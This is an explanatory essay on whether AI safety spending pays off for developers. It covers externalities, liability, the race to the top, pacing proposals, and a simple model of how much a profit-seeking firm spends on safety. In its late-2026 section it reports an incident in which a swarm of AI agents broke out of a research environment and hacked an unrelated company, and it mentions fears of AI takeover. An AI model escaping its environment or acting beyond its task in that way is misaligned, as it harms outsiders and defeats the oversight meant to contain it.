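# Is AI safety good for business? When the claim holds and when it misleads

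## What the claim says and how it can be tested

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. It takes staff, computing power and time, and the companies that build AI pay for much of it. It matters whether they get that money back, because companies don't need a law to make them do what is already profitable.

Many people say that companies recover what they spend on AI safety. In May 2026, an interviewer at Stanford's business school asked Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, whether safety and revenue conflict. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she answered, according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). In an edited transcript, The Transcript Desk's *Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of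 Anthropic*, she argues that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, that businesses dislike risk, and that none of them asks for a model that makes more things up.

In the same answer, Amodei described an exception. Anthropic had held back a powerful new class of model until it could make a wide release safe, even though customers wanted it immediately. She called that kind of caution uncomfortable. Minutes earlier, she had defined safety to include biological weapons, cyber warfare, child safety, misinformation and elections. Corporate buyers who want fewer invented facts are asking for only a small part of safety as she defined it.

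### Three versions of the claim

The win-win claim is that spending on AI safety also benefits the company that spends. People make it in three strengths.

The weak version of the claim is that some safety work earns more than it costs. One good example is enough to prove this, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers developed it as an alignment technique, meaning a way to make an AI system do what people intend, and wanted less toxic and dangerous models. AE Studio, a firm that does alignment research, points out in *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* that the leading labs adopted RLHF mostly because it makes models much better at tasks and conversation.

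The middle version of the claim is that competition rewards the safer company. This requires buyers to be able to tell which supplier is safer and to care enough to accept a higher price or a later release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes this view. He told Fortune (2026) that a safety-first position has assured corporate buyers that Anthropic's models carry less risk than those of competitors. In *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* (WIRED, December 2025), Daniela Amodei drew a comparison with carmakers' crash tests and asked why a customer would switch to a product that scores lower. Anthropic hopes for a further step, in which rivals copy its precautions, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes this as a "race to the top".

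The strong version takes two forms that fit together poorly. One is that private incentives suffice, so companies will do enough about safety without being made to. An opinion piece in SiliconANGLE (2024) comes close to this view, arguing that customers will not forgive a careless company and that self-interest will make companies careful, though the writer still wants some government guardrails. The other form is that safety rules cost business nothing on net. In the Los Angeles Times (2024), a startup founder defended SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that never became law, by saying it would not impede the startup's growth. But the bill's standards would have applied to the large models on which startups build, so the founder's company would not have had to meet them.

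People who want rules usually have to deny that incentives are enough. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores argues that a race to market punishes companies for being reasonable, and that regulation can fix this without harming innovation. Anthropic, one of the main proponents of the middle version, also rejects the idea that the market is enough. When it backed SB 53, a later California bill on transparency, it warned that without the law companies may have incentives to put growth ahead of safety, according to Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*.

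In argument, people often shift between versions of the claim, nearly always from a weaker one to a stronger one. According to eWeek's *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that new computing power is going into accuracy, reasoning and self-correction, and that an AI takeover is "extremely unlikely". He had already used RLHF as an example of how faster progress makes AI safer, in Goldman Sachs' *Nvidia CEO Huang urges faster AI development to make it safer*. Customers pay for accuracy, but that is very little evidence that anyone will pay to prevent a takeover.

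AE Studio's essay makes a similar argument more carefully. It lists ten papers in which techniques "often framed as 'safety measures'" also improve performance, and suggests that alignment could become necessary to compete. AE Studio picked the papers because they show this benefit, and the title of one, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, presupposes that safety work can reduce performance. AE Studio also concedes in a footnote that such methods are "highly unlikely to be sufficient" for superintelligent systems. Read with that footnote, the essay is decent evidence for the weak version of the claim but very little evidence for the strong one.

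### Four kinds of safety

Much of the slippage happens because one word covers four jobs with different victims.

Reliability protects the business that buys the model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), Nikita Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that offer their clients a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay for a safer model. The win-win claim should be most likely to hold in cases like this, where the buyer also bears the loss.

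Protecting users from harm to themselves is harder to sell, because a user may like the thing that does the harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of language models that developers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so a buyer who compared test scores would have missed the difference. Users also get attached to a model's manner. The technology publisher O'Reilly mentions a backlash over the lost "personality" of GPT-4. The user and the user's family suffer the harm, and the company loses money only if they notice, leave or sue.

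Preventing misuse protects people who have no dealings with the company. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malware, and someone recently used it to steal Mexican government data, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. In such cases, the paying customer may be the criminal. The company pays for the filters, honest customers get little benefit from them, and victims bear the harm from any misuse the filters miss.

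The last job is to prevent catastrophe, including loss of human control over AI systems. Everyone is a potential victim, and the damage can exceed the company's value. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from Dean Ball, who, according to 80,000 Hours, is a self-described regulation sceptic and was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan. Suppose an attacker uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The company would be insolvent long before it had paid in full. As Lawfare explains, lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and its victims absorb the shortfall.

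Developers already have a real motive to avoid a disaster, since even a billion dollars of harm would be awful for them. But that motive stops growing once the harm is large enough to ruin them, however much larger the harm could be. Even the prospect of being among the victims may not deter them. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives two reasons: what a developer personally stands to lose by running such a risk can be small compared with the benefits, and a developer who expects others to go ahead anyway gains little by abstaining.

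### Where the gains and losses land

Economists have words for these differences.

A company's *private return* on a safety measure is what the company gains, such as the profit from a contract that a bank signs because the model invents fewer figures. The *social return* is the total gain to everyone, including the company and, in this example, the bank's customers, who act on fewer false figures. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither seller nor buyer, such as the savings a pensioner loses to a fraudster who uses a chatbot.

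Externalities can also be positive. Safety research mostly produces ideas, which rivals can use without paying for them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, concludes that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, both for this reason and because the costs are fixed and upfront.

The *captured share* is the fraction of the harm from an unsafe product that the company bears through lost sales, damages, fines or insurance premiums. If an AI agent does $10 million of damage to strangers and its developer loses $1 million, the captured share is a tenth. This fraction depends heavily on the law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that companies which expect no liability have no reason to insure against harm to customers or third parties, and "inadequate incentives" to reduce it. The liability rules for AI agents remain unsettled.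 Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only for carelessness, and over how to divide payment among the model maker, cloud provider, deployer and user, which would affect the model maker's captured share.

An *alignment tax* is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. For example, Anthropic runs programs called classifiers that screen for information about biological weapons. These add about 5% to the cost of running its models, according to the investing platform Longport's summary of an essay by Dario Amodei.

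The opposite of an alignment tax is an *alignment windfall*, a safety measure that also brings its developer a short-term commercial gain. The idea comes from *Discovering Alignment Windfalls Reduces AI Risk*, which Elicit, the maker of an AI research assistant, published on its blog in February 2024 and which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. An investment is a windfall if the company expects it to help align transformative AI and it has a positive net effect on the bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months. If the net effect is negative, it is a tax. RLHF counts as a windfall even though it made up an estimated 5% to 20% of the total cost of one early OpenAI model. Tools for inspecting a model's inner workings also count if customers will buy them. Elicit gives its own product as an example. The product splits research questions into small steps that a person can check, which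 matters to its users because they stake their reputations on the answers.

The post argues that startups look for money in the places they already know, under time pressure, and keep good finds secret. It concludes that people who care about safety should look for windfalls and publicise them, while regulation and public awareness turn more taxes into windfalls. Elicit has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the post's claims are modest. It also supports regulation, and in 2024 it expressed doubt that the public knew enough for AI companies to compete on safety as Volvo had done with cars. The definition also has a weakness, because "expects to help" describes a company's belief, and a company can believe that almost anything that sells helps safety.

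### The first dollar and enough dollars

"The first dollar of safety pays" and "enough safety pays" sound alike, and most of the disagreement about the win-win claim lies between them.

A developer that starts from nothing will first fix the faults its customers complain about, which is cheap and keeps those customers. Later repairs cost more and prevent rarer harms, often to strangers. A developer that maximizes its own profit stops spending on safety when the next dollar would return less than a dollar to it. Society as a whole would gain if the developer kept spending until the next dollar prevented less than a dollar of total harm. The gap between these two stopping points grows with the share of harm that falls on strangers, and a simple model can estimate its size. Because every dollar up to the developer's own stopping point is profitable, a developer can truthfully say that safety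 has always been profitable for it and still be spending far too little.

The gap may be enormous for the worst harms. The economist and minister Andrew Leigh argues in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that the people with the most to lose are mostly not yet born. They cannot bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages, so no market reflects their demand for protection.

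The gap varies by field. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say market incentives can favour safety in aviation and self-driving cars, because people can see who caused a crash and the law makes someone pay. They give social media as a counterexample. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that AI safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions". He is not in the strong camp, because he includes regulation. The gap for a given AI harm therefore depends on which of these fields it resembles. An error in a customer's invoice is similar to the aviation case, but a pathogen designed with a model's help is not, because investigators may never trace it to the model.

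### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | Weak version: some safety work pays | Middle version: the safer company wins | Strong version: incentives suffice, or rules cost nothing on net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic theory | When a measure should pay, but not how much | What buyers must know and want for it to hold | Conditions under which it fails, but not the size of the shortfall |
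| Share prices, lawsuits, insurance | Losses that a company could have avoided | Little, since one company's loss need not be a safer rival's gain | Nothing about harms that nobody traced or sued over |
| Experiments and surveys | Whether a safety feature changes what people choose | Whether buyers prefer the safer product once they know which it is | Almost nothing, since outsiders are not the ones choosing |
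| Company sales and decisions | What managers expected to pay off | Behaviour with real money at stake, but mixed up with price and capability | Counterexamples, when a company cuts safety under pressure |
| Studies of rules | Whether a compulsory measure paid for itself | Whether stricter rules helped companies against rivals | The net cost of a rule to business, but not whether companies would have done enough without it |

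Theory is the easiest of these to over-interpret. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells a language model to several competing companies, and only those companies suffer when it misbehaves. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. Competition generally pushes the buying companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, while the provider may spend too little because bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. This is a serious argument that markets reward reliability. But Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, and his main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, so his result does not support the strong version of the claim. In *How to develop AI competitively without falling victim to collective action problems*, Amanda Askell addresses the weaker case and argues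 that competition can push safety spending below what is best for society if market pressure, liability law and regulation together are too weak.

The evidence is weakest on catastrophe. No court has ruled on an AI catastrophe and no share price has fallen after one, so the only evidence is theory and what companies do in anticipation. There is much more evidence about reliability, which makes it tempting to treat that evidence as if it covered other kinds of safety too.

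If a study finds that a safety rule costs businesses money, that refutes one form of the strong version of the claim. It is only weak evidence against the rule itself, which may prevent far more harm than it costs. Advocates who promise that a rule will cost nothing make it look like a failure if it does have a cost, even when its benefits justify that cost.

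## How advocates and AI companies have argued that safety pays

### OpenAI in 2019

In *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (July 2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark of OpenAI set out both the case that safety is profitable and the main objection to it. They argued that a company generally serves its own economic interest by selling products that pose no risk to society. For example, people wouldn't pay much for a car without working brakes. This is the weak version of the win-win claim, or a slightly stronger one.

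They then explained how it fails when several companies are building similar products. Each may rush for fear that a rival will get to market first, even though all of them might prefer to compete with safe products. They imagined a company with a very good image recognition model that it knows its engineers have not properly tested in the real world. The company releases the model anyway, because a competitor might otherwise take the niche.

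So a company's incentive to be careful depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Askell, Brundage and Clark listed five conditions that make care more likely:

- Companies trust each other to take precautions too.
- They all gain a lot if development goes safely.
- A careful company loses little when a rival cheats. When the EU banned lead solder in electronics, a manufacturer that kept using lead couldn't sell there, so it was no threat to those that had switched.
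- Cheating brings little advantage. A USB plug that departs from the standard fits almost nothing.
- A failure at one company hurts the whole industry. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up and paid for their own inspection body.

The solder example works because there was a law. The paper also notes that airlines as a sector benefit commercially from governments' vigilance about safety. This is a mild form of the claim that rules cost business nothing on net, but the gain goes to the sector as a whole. A passenger who trusts flying may buy a ticket from any airline, so no single airline has reason to pay the full cost of building that trust.

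### The race to the top

Clark left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, and by 2024 he was making the argument much more boldly. He told TIME that Anthropic's essential bet is that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money", which is the middle version of the claim without any qualification. He added that he welcomed competition.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until its safety measures were strong enough. Dario Amodei said he hoped this would press competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies by then.

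But the same article describes a safety decision that probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Amodei compared the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both act selfishly.

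Suppose two labs each earn $3 billion if both spend three months on testing, and $2 billion if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns $5 billion and the other earns nothing. Each lab earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn $2 billion each instead of $3 billion.

Amodei was describing the market as Anthropic found it, but he said he wanted to change the industry so that there is no such dilemma. Clark was describing the market that Anthropic hoped to create. If buyers disliked untested products enough that a lab rushing alone earned only $2.5 billion, testing would become the better response to a rival that tests. It would still be the worse response to a rival that rushes, because a lab that waits alone would still earn nothing. To remove the dilemma, buyers would also have to keep more than $2 billion of business for the slower lab, which they did not do in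 2022.

Anthropic's legal form is also hard to reconcile with Clark's bet, because Anthropic would not need legal room to give up profit if safer technology always made more money. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public mission against returns to investors. Amodei told TIME that Anthropic mostly runs like a normal business, but that this structure lets it do the right thing when something affects people "outside the market transaction" who never consented to it. Such effects are very close to what economics textbooks call externalities.

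Two years later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave a fuller account of how the race to the top is supposed to work, with customers playing only a small part. The race means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. Amodei's main example is hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

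This is a better argument than the one about customers, at least for harm to outsiders. A bank that buys a chatbot has little reason to care whether someone else uses the same model to design a pathogen, but a researcher choosing between two job offers may care a great deal. If talented people will turn down a careless employer, the company bears some of the harm to strangers through higher hiring costs, which raises the captured share.

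The effect works only for practices that job candidates can see, and only while enough of the people the labs want to hire share these concerns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise a practice because they think it will help them fit in. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

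### Selling safety to businesses

By the end of 2025, Anthropic could cite large sales. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, a profile by the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2025), has a chapter headed "Safety leads to sales". Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and what businesses want, because businesses value trust and reliability. A manager at Salesforce, the business software company, said that its clients in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure.

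These statements support the middle version for reliability and, to a small extent, for preventing misuse. Kahn reports that many business customers find it harder to push Claude into producing hate speech, company secrets or instructions for a bioweapon. A bank doesn't want a chatbot carrying its logo to produce any of these. The defences that protect the bank's reputation also protect the public, so the bank pays for some safety that benefits strangers. It has no such reason to pay for checks on a criminal who opens an account with Anthropic directly.

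Other statements in the profile use "safety" to mean ordinary reliability. Kate Jensen, who ran Anthropic's business in the Americas, explained customers' trust with the question "Does the model do what you asked it to do?", a standard every software company wants to meet. Kahn concludes that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did better at the tasks they cared about, above all coding. The design company Figma, for example, chose Claude for a product that builds working apps because Claude wrote better code.

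Amodei also argued that selling to businesses brings a company's incentives closer to safety, whereas companies that serve consumers tend to sell advertising, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. This is plausible for Anthropic, but its choice of customers doesn't change the consumer market. If Anthropic doesn't sell AI companions, the people who want one will get it elsewhere.

In the WIRED interview of the same month, Daniela Amodei made the comparison with crash tests. A driver notices missing brakes, the example in OpenAI's 2019 post, within seconds, but almost no driver can judge how a car will behave in a crash. Crash safety therefore became a selling point only once someone tested the cars and published the scores. Her analogy supports the middle version only if AI has trusted public tests for the harms in question.

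In February 2026 her brother, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under an incredible amount of commercial pressure and that its safety work made this "even harder for ourselves", as Fortune (2026) reported. Three months later, Daniela Amodei told the Stanford audience that safety was really good for business. Both can be right, because some safety measures help sales and others don't, but a listener can't tell from either statement which ones do.

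### Safety as a product

Many advocates outside the large labs make a different commercial argument, that people should found companies to sell safety tests, monitors, filters and tools for inspecting models. Elicit's essay on alignment windfalls and AE Studio's comparison with clean energy both lean towards this view. A non-profit research group depends on a few donors, whereas a company with paying customers can grow with demand and offer salaries closer to those of the big labs. The company also learns quickly whether its tool works on real systems, because customers stop paying if it doesn't.

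Advocates usually compare AI safety to cybersecurity. Businesses buy firewalls, monitoring and simulated attacks from specialists, mostly because a break-in would cost them money. As they hand more work to AI agents, they should also want protection from the agents' mistakes and from people who hijack them. The two fields already overlap in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The Salesforce clients who asked for Claude because they thought it was more secure are a small piece of evidence for this demand.

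The analogy is useful partly because cybersecurity has the same flaw. A company will pay well to stop criminals from stealing its trade secrets, because it bears the loss. It will pay much less to keep its computers out of a botnet, a network of hijacked machines used to attack others, because it may hardly notice the hijacking. An industry that depends on selling AI safety will face the same pattern of demand, and investors will push it to focus on the harms its customers feel.

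A profitable safety start-up is about the best possible evidence for the weak version of the claim. Unlike the big labs' statements, it also makes precautions cheaper for everyone, because outsiders can buy or copy its tools. Askell, Brundage and Clark suggested in 2019 that making precautions cheaper and easier would reduce the temptation to skip them. But for-profit safety work can't replace grants or public money for measures that no customer wants at any price.

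### Slow followers

The most common objection to the race to the top is that it is slow and voluntary. Anthropic often cites its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, as the best example of the race at work. Meta, which was also building very capable models, published its own framework 17 months later. That is a long time for a competitor to go without one in a field where a model can go out of date within months.

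It is also doubtful how much Anthropic influenced Meta's framework. Meta published it about a week before a deadline that the leading AI companies had accepted at a government summit in Seoul. That deadline explains the timing at least as well as Anthropic's example does.

The content of Meta's framework was weak too. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a model crossed one of Meta's danger thresholds only if it had all the capabilities needed for a given threat. A model that helped with only one important step towards a weapon could therefore escape the extra precautions. The advocacy group also noted that nothing in the United States required Meta to follow its own framework. A company that wants to look responsible can copy the form of a rival's policy much more cheaply than its substance, and most buyers will not read far enough to notice the difference.

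Companies that lead on safety can also weaken their commitments. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, told TIME in 2024 that voluntary processes like Anthropic's "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". He wanted governments to build rules around them. His warning has seemed more justified since February 2026, when Anthropic loosened its own policy.

Mowshowitz's more basic complaint is that Anthropic wants to be among the leaders so that it can pull its rivals upwards, but leading also makes everyone build faster. He thinks that the "top" to which it pulls them is still far from safe enough, and that this makes the trade a poor one. Amodei admits the tension and says Anthropic has handled it imperfectly. He also says in a footnote that a company can still pull others upwards to some extent without being in front, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason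 not to insist on leading.

Anthropic has a good reply to the first objection. It never relied on competition alone, as its backing of SB 53 showed. The plan Amodei described in 2024 included regulation, and he had testified before the Senate in 2023. In a passage of his November 2026 essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he asks for regulation "in addition to" existing liability rules and opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further. So the objection defeats the strong version of the argument, which relies on competition alone and which Anthropic doesn't hold. But Anthropic has no phrase for its support of regulation as memorable as "race to the top", so people who hear only that slogan may take it for the whole plan.

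Anthropic's calls for law have brought the opposite accusation, that it wants rules only it can easily meet. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, published in August 2026, Kahn (2026) responds that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000. He grants that rules reduce the number somewhat and that big chains probably comply more easily, but argues that the public is better off anyway. Accepting that rules have a cost to business is more sensible than promising that they cost nothing.

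### The turn of late 2026

In September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI becomes more dangerous when commercial incentives set off "a race to the bottom". He argued that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

Amodei gave two reasons. One was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

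The July incident, which helped change Amodei's mind, hurt nobody and did what he called "minimal" economic damage. That matters for the win-win claim because a company that adjusted its safety spending to its losses would have changed little in response.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. This needs government support because some of the coordination is legally difficult. The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

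That last phrase is true of only one kind of cost. If every lab waits two months, none of them loses ground to another, so coordination removes the penalty for being the only careful company, which was central to Amodei's prisoner's dilemma. But waiting still costs the labs money because they all sell the new model two months later, and their customers go without it in the meantime.

Some supporters of a slowdown say that even this cost is an illusion. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) made the case to people who want fast progress, under the line "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This applies the win-win claim to the speed of a whole industry. It could be right if a serious accident would otherwise halt development. But the gain would go to the industry, as it does with airlines, and a single company could still do better by letting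 the others slow down while it did not.

OpenAI took a similar position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Amodei's first essay by backing safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

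OpenAI argued that labs need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. As evidence, it cited its own pause that September in training and testing its most capable models, which came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company that wants its rivals to accept the same restraint has an obvious motive to say this. Even so, a leading developer stated plainly that an important safety measure had lost it ground.

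The proposal is incomplete by the conditions OpenAI set out in 2019. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Labs have little reason to trust one another without checks, and a careful lab is still exposed to a rival that cheats if there are no penalties. Amodei's resident evaluators would help labs trust one another but do little to protect a careful lab from a cheating rival. The labs would need something like the solder rule for that, which kept cheats out of the market.

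Amodei published his second essay on the same day. It proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier overall. Anthropic also began to act on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

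The law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own 14-day wait gives a rough idea of how much less it will do alone than Amodei thinks everyone should do. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh, who cites Reuters. Investors may have thought caution was good for business. They may equally have thought the delay was too short to matter and welcomed the prospect of rules for Anthropic's rivals, and one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

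### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who writes about the politics and history of technology, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but concluded that nobody should rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he wrote that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". His evidence was that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

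That evidence is weaker than it looks. Amodei's theory has always required Anthropic to be large and successful, so one would expect a share sale from him whether or not he is sincere, and Karpf grants that he is. A better test is whether Anthropic gives up something it wants. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in late September, complained that the labs had endorsed pacing and then kept releasing stronger models. The complaint was fair when it appeared, though the six-week delay answers a small part of it.

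Karpf's argument about the evaluators is stronger. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited in by a lab have no such power. He also asks who will pay them. He says he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Any start-up that sells safety audits to the labs will face the same problem, since its customers can choose a more lenient auditor.

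Karpf's remedy, however, seems to conflict with the word "cannot". He argues that AI companies would slow themselves down if the law made them pay when their products hack websites and the government strictly enforced it. Safety would then be in their interest, because the law would have raised the captured share. So his real objection, and a good one, is to letting companies write the rules that set their own incentives. His remedy also weakens once a company can't afford the damages it would owe. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but not sufficient on its own, and Amodei agrees.

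### Did the companies abandon the claim?

Anthropic and OpenAI have narrowed their claim that safety pays. Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that his theory of change remains the same and that the race to the top is a powerful way to counteract the race to the bottom. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman still credit commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Neither company has withdrawn the weak version of the claim, and Anthropic still holds the middle version for practices that recruits, customers or journalists can see and reward.

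The exception is the time spent on safety. Clark's bet in 2024 was about "safer technology" in general, but by November 2026 both companies were saying that a lab that takes longer to make a model safe loses ground to labs that don't, and that only common rules can fix this. Amodei adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If so, Anthropic knew at the time that the middle version was false in those cases.

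How much this exception matters depends on how much time safety work takes. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and in his first essay he writes of gaining an extra year or two. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A company can justify a six-week delay to its shareholders as a way to protect its reputation, but if Lifland is right, most of the necessary safety work goes far beyond what it could justify that way.

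## What economic theory says about one company's spending on safety

A company that cares only about profit will still spend something on safety. A simple economic model can show how much, and how far this falls short of what would be best for everyone. The model leaves out competition between developers, which can raise or lower a company's spending.

### Where the company stops

Suppose a company is preparing to release an AI agent. A bad failure would do harm worth D dollars. The probability of that failure, p(s), falls as the company's safety spending, s, rises. The company bears only the captured share, a, of any harm, so it tries to make this sum as small as possible:

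*s + a × D × p(s)*

It stops spending when the next dollar would save it only a dollar:

*a × D × (fall in p from one more dollar) = 1.*

Society bears all the harm, so setting a = 1 gives the best level of spending for society. Economists have long used this set-up for accidents of every kind. Shavell (1986) applied it in *The Judgment Proof Problem* to anyone who can make an accident less likely by taking care.

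In a hypothetical example, a failure does $1,000 million of harm and has probability p(s) = 0.1 × exp(−s/10), where s is safety spending in millions of dollars. The risk starts at 10% and halves with every $6.9 million spent. The first $1 million lowers the risk by about one percentage point, which prevents about $10 million of expected harm, and each additional million prevents less than the one before.

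| Captured share | Company spends | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone | Spending plus expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 or less | $0 | 10% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 0.2 | $6.9 million | 5% | $50 million | $56.9 million |
| 0.5 | $16.1 million | 2% | $20 million | $36.1 million |
| 1 (best for society) | $23.0 million | 1% | $10 million | $33.0 million |

A company with a captured share of 0.2 spends $6.9 million on safety, which cuts its own expected loss from $20 million to $10 million. Spending another $16.1 million would save society a further $40 million, but only $8 million of that would go to the company, so a manager who wants to maximize profit won't spend it.

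If the captured share is 0.1 or less, the company spends nothing, because even the first and most effective million dollars of spending saves it no more than a million. Society gets most of the benefit of a higher captured share well before the company bears all of the harm. Raising the share from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the total cost to society by $20.8 million, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers the cost by only another $3.1 million.

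But a higher captured share leaves the company worse off. Its own safety spending and expected losses together rise from $16.9 million at a share of 0.2 to $26.1 million at 0.5. In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, fines similarly increase investment in safety and reduce profits.

An alignment windfall raises safety spending but doesn't close the gap. Suppose each dollar of safety work also improves the product enough to bring in 50 cents of extra profit. The company then spends $13.9 million, and the risk falls to 2.5%. But society gains those 50 cents too, so the best level of spending for society rises to $30.0 million, and the company is still $16.1 million short. An alignment tax can be much more damaging. If each dollar of safety work costs another dollar in lost performance, the company spends nothing, though the best level for society would be $16.1 million.

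### Whether to release at all

A company that bears only part of the harm may also release products that it should hold back. Suppose the agent would earn $30 million before safety costs, and customers value it at exactly what they pay. With a captured share of 0.2, the company's own safety spending and expected harm come to $16.9 million, so it releases the agent. Society as a whole gains $30 million but bears $56.9 million in safety spending and expected harm. Even the best possible level of safety spending would only lower that total to $33.0 million, which is still more than the gain, so the company should wait until safety gets cheaper.

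*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies that expose themselves and others to cyberattacks by deploying AI. In its model, outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar the company loses, so the captured share is 1/(1 + e). If outsiders lose four dollars for every dollar the company loses, the share is a fifth. The amount of deployment that is best for society is never more than the company chooses, and is sometimes zero even when the company would profit from deploying.

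### When the victim is the buyer

In the $1,000 million example, $200 million of the harm might fall on customers and $800 million on strangers. If customers who leave or demand lower prices cost the company $120 million, and strangers who sue win $80 million, the captured share is ($120 million + $80 million) / $1,000 million, or 0.2.

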